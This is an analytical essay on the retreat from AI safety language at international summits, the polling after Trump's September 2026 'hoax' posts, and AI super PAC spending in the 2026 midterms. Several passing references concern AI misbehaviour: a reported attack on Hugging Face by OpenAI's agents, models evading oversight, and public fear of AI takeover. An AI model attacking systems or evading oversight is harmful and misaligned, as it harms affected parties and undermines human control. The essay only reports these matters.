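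The 2026 New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, dropped even the general language about safety and contains neither the word "safety" nor "risk". In its section on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments favored "industry-led voluntary measures". One phrase seems to come from the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks. In New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained "important".

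Companies also changed what they promised. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian firms among those that made "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" in New Delhi. They promised to publish data on how people use AI (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) and to improve how they test models in different languages. Both are reasonable goals, but they have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

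### Vance's speech and two refusals to sign

In Paris on February 11, 2025, JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building," according to The Journal. He called the Biden administration far too risk averse and mocked Kamala Harris's speech at a summit two years earlier. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

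Most of this was ordinary deregulatory politics, but the attack on Harris also linked AI safety to the Democrats for any Republican who saw a clip of the speech. That link is the kind of elite cue that Zaller described. Business took the speech as a change of direction too. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

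The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, Business Standard reported. The best guide to the American reason is Vance's speech, in which he argued that governments were too worried about AI's dangers. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. If we take both governments at their word, their complaints were nearly opposite, since Britain thought the statement neglected some of AI's dangers. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, but its stated reason does fit the text, which hardly mentions security.

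Vance's speech can't have caused the weak language on safety. EU member states finished approving the statement on the evening of February 6, five days before he spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The drafters knew that Trump had won and could have softened the text hoping the US would sign. But they kept references to gender equality and sustainable development, which would be odd in a text meant to please his administration.

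### Britain renames its institute

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

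The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), and closer links to the defense ministry's scientists. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for public services and growth. The government also narrowed the institute's work, saying in a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks.

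Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Sims that the focus had been on security from the start. Both men had an interest in playing down the change, so the institute's later work is better evidence. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which by then had £27 million in total funding. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which is much closer to what AI safety advocates worry about most than to fraud and cyberattacks. The institute also began joint research with Google DeepMind on subjects including how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

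The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name, but most of the work that safety advocates supported continued. Critics of AI's present harms had more to complain about. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory, arguing that using frontier AI in national security creates serious risks of its own. A few months later, the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and kept most of its work.

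In Britain, the parties took the opposite roles from their American counterparts. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit, and a Labour government later removed "safety" from the institute's name. AI safety is therefore not inherently tied to the left, although some American conservatives see it as left-wing.

### The network and the scientific report

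Two technical projects that began at the early summits survived. One is the network of government institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Members of the network disagreed over its name. At a meeting in 2025, American officials proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and British officials proposed "Security", each matching their own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety", according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In December the members settled on a name with none of these words, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations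 driven forward*.

But the members still worked together on testing AI models, and the United States took part even though its administration dislikes international rules on AI. The American institute hosted the December meeting in San Diego, where researchers compared methods for automated tests. NIST, the US standards agency, reported a preliminary consensus on good practice and said discussions would continue at the New Delhi summit.

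The other project is the scientific assessment now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it, and the renamed institute houses its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated members to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States backed the first report but declined to back the second, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* doesn't list it among the panel members. Panel members give only technical feedback and endorse no policy, so fear of being tied to particular rules wouldn't explain the American absence.

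American officials may be more willing to cooperate on projects without "safety" in the title, but these two projects also differ in membership. The network is a small group of mostly friendly governments in which the American institute can lead, while the report's panel is much larger and includes China.

The plan for common thresholds did not survive, at least in the summit texts. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any. This is a loss for AI safety advocates. Governments can learn more about what a model can do from better tests, but without a threshold, nobody has agreed how dangerous a result has to be before someone must act on it.

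### Which explanations fit the documents?

**The hosts' aims** best explain how the change began, because a government that wants to attract investors has little reason to open a summit with talk of catastrophe. South Korea left "Safety" out of its summit's title, and the leaders there listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Their May 2024 declaration refers to the "upcoming AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had chosen their title almost six months before the American election. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both the Paris and New Delhi summits as partly trade fairs and advertisements for the host's AI industry.

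The priorities of poorer countries clearly influenced what went into the later texts. The first priority in the Paris statement is access to AI, and the New Delhi declaration opens with "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used such a slogan, and meant it as praise for India. But these priorities don't explain why the later texts left out the severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Seoul text on weapons and on models that evade oversight. That text also has a long section on sharing AI's benefits, so one document could evidently cover both subjects.

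The change of US administration matters more for what happened afterward. American officials refused to sign in Paris, tried to rename the network and withdrew support from the scientific report. In New Delhi the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing of it. A draft dated February 10, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the "security" wording that governments adopted, but it doesn't show who chose that wording. The Indian hosts may have written it to win American support, American negotiators may have asked for it, or it may simply have been wording that none of the 90 governments, including those of Russia and Iran, objected to.

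Economic competition is visible nearly everywhere. The UK government titled its press release on the renamed institute *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and AI companies announced deals with Indian firms throughout the New Delhi summit. Anton Leicht pointed out to Perrigo that companies in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, build almost all frontier AI, so the other governments at a summit lack the leverage to force a serious negotiation. Those governments largely competed for data centers and contracts instead.

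These texts offer less support for the idea that Europeans softened the language because they feared overregulation. The Paris signatories called for conditions in which innovation could thrive, but unlike Vance, they didn't complain about existing rules. European governments may well have had this fear, but the statement they approved isn't evidence of it.

Fatigue with extinction warnings is even harder to find in the documents, partly because no summit text used the word "extinction". Vance's "hand-wringing" sounds like impatience, but he is only one politician, and leaders kept inviting people who issue warnings. In New Delhi, OpenAI's Sam Altman said early superintelligence could be only a couple of years away and warned of global totalitarianism. At their first AI summit, held in Dublin in November 2026, EU leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn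 about AI, and from the head of the French AI company Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

Discussion of severe risks also continued at the United Nations. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described avoiding catastrophic harm as part of the dialogue's central question. Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series in June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" among the summit's priorities. This brings back the word "safe" but applies it to how people use AI, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul had also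 worried about what AI systems might do on their own.

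## Did Trump's "hoax" campaign of September 2026 change Republican opinion?

Within a few days in September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies said development should slow down, and Trump dismissed AI safety advocates' main fear, an AI takeover, as a hoax. Political scientists rarely get to study such a clear elite cue on an issue where the two parties' voters have differed so little. Polls from the following weeks don't show that Republicans became less worried about AI's dangers. At most, they show that Republicans came to like AI more, and Trump may not have been the reason.

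### Seven days in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8. Around that time, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at roughly 10%, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Many people were already uneasy about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

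As the warnings spread on social media, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked it to the election season and growing competition from open-source AI, as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, soon called for restraint too. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Google's leaders did as well. Sacks replied that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. But a company that did so alone might lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

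Trump first responded on Sunday during a trip to Ireland, blaming "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he posted six times on his social network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear of AI taking over was "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He said AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference for tech executives and investors, when he took a call from Trump. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

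Trump and his allies in the tech industry gave conflicting accounts of why the leading AI companies want regulation. The allies say the companies want rules that would protect their dominance, while Trump asked why they wanted rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But Trump's message was simple for voters, and he compared the issue to two disputes in which most Republicans already knew their side. In Zaller's model, a label like "hoax" helps people recognize the other party's message and reject it.

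Trump may have weakened his message by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against data centers as well as AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published the same day by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that Republicans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Among the strongest MAGA supporters, 42% opposed one and 25% supported it. Many of Trump's most loyal voters were therefore among the data center opponents he was attacking.

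### Republicans who wouldn't say "hoax"

Democratic leaders agreed that AI was urgent but not on what to do about it, so their voters could learn that AI was dangerous without learning which policy the party favored. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting on AI, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make it a top priority. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.

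House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by interpreting his words narrowly. He said the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years, and he pointed out that the election was 49 days away. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than what Trump wrote, because someone can expect humanity to survive the decade and still think AI-assisted cyberattacks are a serious danger. On the Sunday before the posts, Johnson had rejected an emergency moratorium but said he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet and agree on an approach to safety.

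Other Republicans openly contradicted the president. Raw Story reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told MS NOW, a cable news channel, that they took AI's risks seriously. "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis. Senator John Kennedy worried about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems stop working for people. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

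The dozen or so Republicans who disagreed with Trump were a small share of those in Congress, and lawmakers who agreed with him had less reason to talk to MS NOW. Disagreeing also carried fairly little political risk. The House had passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers and recessed that week until after the election, so few of these members would soon have to vote against the president's position. But their comments affect how we should read the polls, because Republicans who followed the news heard some of their own politicians say the danger was real.

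Before Trump's posts, Republican voters had also heard warnings about AI from candidates. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, had said Amodei's warning convinced him that "we must slow down development".

### Comparing the polls

The widest party gap in these polls comes from a regular poll by YouGov and The Economist. Between September 18 and 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said that AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) had found that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Comparing these results doesn't show that Trump opened a gap of more than 20 points, because the July figures include people who considered AI only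 somewhat risky, while the September figures count only those who called the risks very serious.

However, the two questions measure different levels of concern. If 85% of each party saw at least some risk, but 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered it very serious, the same people polled on the same day would show no party gap on the Wisconsin question and a 24-point gap on the YouGov one. Republicans may therefore have been less intensely worried than Democrats all along.

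Other evidence suggests that Republicans were already less worried than Democrats before Trump's posts. In a March YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the chance that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI itself rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov had published these figures by September 15, so few if any of the people it questioned could have seen Trump's posts. A large ideological gap had therefore opened before he called the danger a hoax, nearly all of it because liberals had become more concerned. Climate opinion followed a similar pattern for much of its history.

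Only Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, asked Republicans the same question in December, September and October. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports net favorability, the share with a favorable view of AI minus the share with an unfavorable one.

Two other surveys measured opinion among the public as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026)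 that AI was moving too fast.

| Question | Earlier answers | Later answers | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' net favorability toward AI (Navigator Research) | +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 | +15 on October 1–5 | Yes |
| Concern about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | September 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | Yes, but the later answers mostly came before Trump's posts |
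| How risky AI is | July: Democrats 85%, Republicans 84% "at least somewhat" (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | September 18–21: Democrats 53%, Republicans 29% "very serious" (YouGov) | No |
| AI is moving or developing too fast | May: Democrats 77%, Republicans 68% (YouGov) | October: 64% of all adults (AP-NORC, in Scripps News) | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | March: 55% of all adults (Bloomberg) | September: 53% of all adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Yes, for adults as a whole |

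The 71% and 64% figures come from different pollsters, so the apparent fall between them doesn't establish that opinion changed. Even the choice of answer options can affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that when a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it (37% did in Pew's survey), which leaves fewer on either side. All five surveys he compared found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but their percentages varied.

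Navigator's figures are the best evidence that Republicans changed their minds after the posts, though there are several reasons to be careful with them. In September, 47% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48% unfavorably. By early October, 54% viewed it favorably and 39% unfavorably, a 16-point rise in net favorability.

Chance could explain much of the change. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, which is typical of a national poll of 1,000 people, net favorability could differ by 13 points between two surveys without a real change in opinion. The October figure was also close to December 2025's, so September may have been a temporary dip after weeks of bad news about AI.

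Democrats and independents also seem to have warmed to AI. Net favorability among all respondents rose 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were 40% of the sample, their 16-point rise would account for 6.4 of those points, and the other 3.6 would require an average rise of about 6 points among everyone else. Trump's posts would not obviously make Democrats like AI more. Fading alarm would explain a rise among both Republicans and everyone else, although Trump's influence could account for some of the larger rise among Republicans.

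The exact dates of Navigator's earlier interviews in September also matter. Interviews before September 12 would not reflect the executives' calls to slow down, and interviews after September 14 would already include any immediate effect of the posts.

### What else happened that month

Trump's effect would be hard to isolate even with perfectly matched polls, because his posts came two days after Amodei's essay. If the essay and the other warnings made Republicans more worried and Trump's posts made them less worried, polls might show little change, just as they would if neither had any effect. Trump's posts may also have spread the warnings to people who hadn't heard them.

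Other news in the same period included a fall in stock prices, a Microsoft code of conduct about keeping AI under human control, and plans for a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The midterm election was also seven weeks away. Near an election, voters hear more from both parties and may be more inclined to give the answer that suits their own party.

Republicans also received mixed cues from people they like. Musk, whose net favorability among Republicans was +31 in Navigator's October survey, had joined the calls to slow down. Trump's message became less clear when he met tech executives at a summit later in September. He said AI companies should "self-regulate", which implies there is something to regulate, and he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

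The cue was also not entirely new. Trump had promoted fast AI development since returning to office, so attentive Republicans already knew roughly where he stood. Less attentive people may have missed the September quarrel. In early October, 83% of Americans told Navigator Research they were unfamiliar with Amodei, whom Trump had attacked by name.

Researchers often deal with this kind of problem by using a comparison group. Democrats lived through the same news, so one could subtract their change in opinion from the Republicans' change:

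Estimated effect = (change among Republicans) − (change among Democrats)

YouGov's question about the end of humanity shows how this method can mislead. With conservatives in place of Republicans and liberals in place of Democrats, the result is:

(44 − 45) − (61 − 42) = −1 − 19 = −20 points

Conservatives' concern fell by only one point. The effect on them looks large because the calculation assumes that they would have become as worried as liberals did if Republican leaders had said nothing. Perhaps they would have, and Trump's earlier enthusiasm for AI kept them calm. Or perhaps enthusiasm from Trump and his allies made liberals more worried, in which case he influenced his opponents more than his supporters. Either way, the posts of September 14 came too late to explain the difference.

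In a better study, researchers would have interviewed the same Republicans shortly before and after September 14 and asked whether they had heard what Trump said.

### Approving of Trump and believing in the risk

Many polls that autumn asked about Trump's handling of AI, which is a different question from whether AI is dangerous. Their results are easy to misread as evidence about the "hoax" claim.

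In July, the news outlet Puck (2026) and the polling firm Echelon Insights found that 30% of voters approved of how Trump was handling AI and 47% disapproved. The last row below comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, reported in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Poll (2026) | Approve, or say he handles it well | Disapprove, or say he handles it poorly |
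|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | 30% | 47% |
| UMass Poll, published September 14 | 23% | 57% |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | 33% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November (EconoTimes) | 26% | 56% |

Trump's ratings on AI were poor both before and after the posts, and polls with differently worded questions show no clear trend. Only the Massachusetts poll allows a comparison using the same question. The share who thought he handled AI poorly had risen 7 points since March, but that rise came before the posts.

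Much of the disapproval of Trump's handling of AI is probably about Trump in general. In Puck's July poll, 38% strongly disapproved of his handling of AI, and 40% strongly disapproved of his handling of the celebrations for America's 250th anniversary. More people were unsure about AI (22%) than about the anniversary (9%).

Republicans can also disagree with Trump about whether AI is dangerous and still support his policy, especially if they worry about China. In a Politico poll from mid-September, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters gave particular weight to staying ahead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

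Someone could also agree with Trump that AI won't take over and still call AI's risks very serious, because they worry more about people misusing it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

We can infer something about Republicans from that poll even without a breakdown by party, because support for rules was so broad. 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 14% either opposed this or had no opinion. If three in ten people surveyed were Republicans, at least slightly more than half of Republicans supported the standards, even if everyone in that 14% was a Republican. 47% of adults wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.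 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which appeared four days after Trump's posts, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

In early October, most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Because voters faulted Congress too, the result is harder to read as a judgment of Trump alone.

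Which party voters trust on AI is another question, and the polls disagree on it. In April, Fox News found Democrats 5 points ahead. A New York Times/Siena poll released the morning after Trump's posts put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, which was within the margin of error but was their only lead on any issue in the poll (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Navigator had Democrats ahead by 32% to 23%. The 11-point difference between the last two polls isn't good evidence that the posts moved voters toward the Democrats, because Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans" together and counted people who trusted neither party or weren't sure. Those people were the largest group, at 44%, compared with 20% on immigration, an issue the parties have fought over for much longer.

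## Did AI help or hurt candidates in the 2026 midterms?

Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections. The results don't show that anyone lost a seat because they supported stricter AI rules. Many candidates backed by the tech right lost, but most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to tell whether AI contributed to their losses.

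### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the network that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans funded to fight strict AI rules, took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. As Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the method is to build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who want regulation, and give money to allies and potential allies in both parties. The method depends partly on fear, since other politicians may drop a bill if they expect it to bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

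Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary for a New York City House seat. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, the main pro-safety network, spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge, who analyzed federal records for The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on the primaries.

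Bores treated the attack as publicity for his cause. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But he lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a nominee who promised less regulation. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that sponsoring an AI law loses votes. It could still deter other state legislators, most of whom can't count on $15 million from Public First.

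After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests that the New York race and public anger about data centers had made the industry wary. That month, according to Stan, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who spent more?

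Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger rules. The figures come from a tracker by the news outlet Transformer, which uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports of independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

The $44.4 million covers two kinds of groups. Public First wants binding rules for frontier AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage classifies as populist, want to make the AI industry's money a liability for politicians who benefit from it.

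Other counts measure different things. Stan cites a separate tracker of tech money run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) added up donations, including those not yet spent.

| Amount | Who compiled it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Transformer, cited by Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, as of November 6 |
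| $79 million | Molly White, cited by Stan | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge, from FEC records | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries |
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |

The first two totals are fairly close, but counts of a single race can differ a lot. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Gage gives $3.2 million for that race from the FEC record and $4.8 million from press reports. Super PACs also had until December 3 to file their post-election reports, so totals that stop on November 6 may be too low.

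Supporters of stronger rules therefore seem to have outspent the tech right on federal candidates, though not necessarily on politics as a whole. Leading the Future received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to FEC filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The group had just over $20 million left after the election. Independent expenditures on federal candidates don't include overheads, policy advertising, or spending on state elections, where both sides were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The pro-safety side's funding is also partly hidden, because the nonprofit at the center of Public First's network doesn't have to disclose its donors.

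### Party predicted the winners better than AI did

Leading the Future lost all three general-election races that Gage counts as competitive. It backed the Republicans Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive. Most of the network's wins were in safe seats.

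Public First's record depended on party. The table covers the candidates Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party predicted the results for these 13 candidates better than network support did. Twelve were Democrats who won or Republicans who lost, while only 8 were Public First candidates who won or Leading the Future candidates who lost. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

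Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican supported by Public First, was the only exception to the party rule. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), he also benefited from almost $13.5 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent against his opponent, an independent.

The results of individual races give little sign that calling for AI rules helped or hurt candidates. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a seat in Congress. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who had called in September for slower AI development, lost his Senate race, though a pro-AI group had spent about $1 million to support him.

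The populist groups have the most impressive record, since all 11 of their general-election targets lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of a very good year for Democrats.

Democratic lists that had nothing to do with AI did about as well. The Bench, a Democratic group, reported in *Election Night 2026* (2026) that 15 of its 16 candidates had won or were leading. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) acknowledged that the candidates he had recommended to donors mostly won because it was a strong year for Democrats. Democrats also did about four points better than public information had suggested, so even a group that carefully picked close races would have had a flattering record if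 it backed Democrats.

A group can also raise its win rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. White found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that was the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races where they were favored and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman could advertise a success rate of roughly 92%, even though about half its money had gone to losing candidates.

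Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that voters had punished enthusiasm for AI. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans on its early list of defeated incumbents as "AI boosters". That number is evidence of a backlash only if boosters were less common among Republicans who won. NOTUS had rated nearly 70% of the Republicans it could classify as positive about AI, so a random 15 of them would include about 10 or 11. The two outlets used different scales, but the comparison suggests that defeated Republicans were not very different from other Republicans in their support for AI.

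Newsweek's ratings also give reason to doubt that voters judged the parties on AI safety. The average Democrat and Republican in Congress received similar scores on safety and regulation, and differed widely only on data centers. If the ratings are accurate, voters who cared about safety had little reason to prefer either party on that issue.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Many of the advertisements funded by AI money didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's groups praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. If such an advertisement wins votes, it may help elect someone with a particular view on AI, but it doesn't show that voters share that view.

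Candidates and their allies were more willing to bring up AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding tech companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, which cost about $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, the advocacy group had found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies. The group argues that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so they must have had evidence that these worked. That is reasonable, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, so few voters would have learned anything about frontier AI from the messages.

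Some advertisements attacked candidates over the AI industry's spending on their behalf, including one that criticized Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Either attack may have worked, but both Republicans were also running in a very bad year for their party.

### Data centers and the exit poll

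Voters were clearer about data centers when they could vote on them directly. On November 3, 10 states held votes on 41 local ballot measures, nearly half of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

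Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly on these measures. That fits the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community. So did 76% of Democrats, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). But the places that held votes were not a random sample, because a town is more likely to have a measure on the ballot if a developer wants to build there or residents have already organized.

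Voters who rejected data centers may not have chosen their member of Congress on that basis. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% of respondents considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

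These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call prices, health care, Trump and data centers all major factors, but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll suggests that most voters had AI and data centers in mind, while the other two suggest that very few put them first. None of the polls shows how many people would have voted differently if the subject had never come up. A loyal Democrat who dislikes data centers could truthfully call them a major factor even if they didn't change her vote.

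The researchers who ran the Massachusetts poll think Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Reason makes a similar argument but notes, as evidence against it, that Democrats who stressed data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that this happened because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who lost, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who won, had both become more skeptical of data centers before the election.

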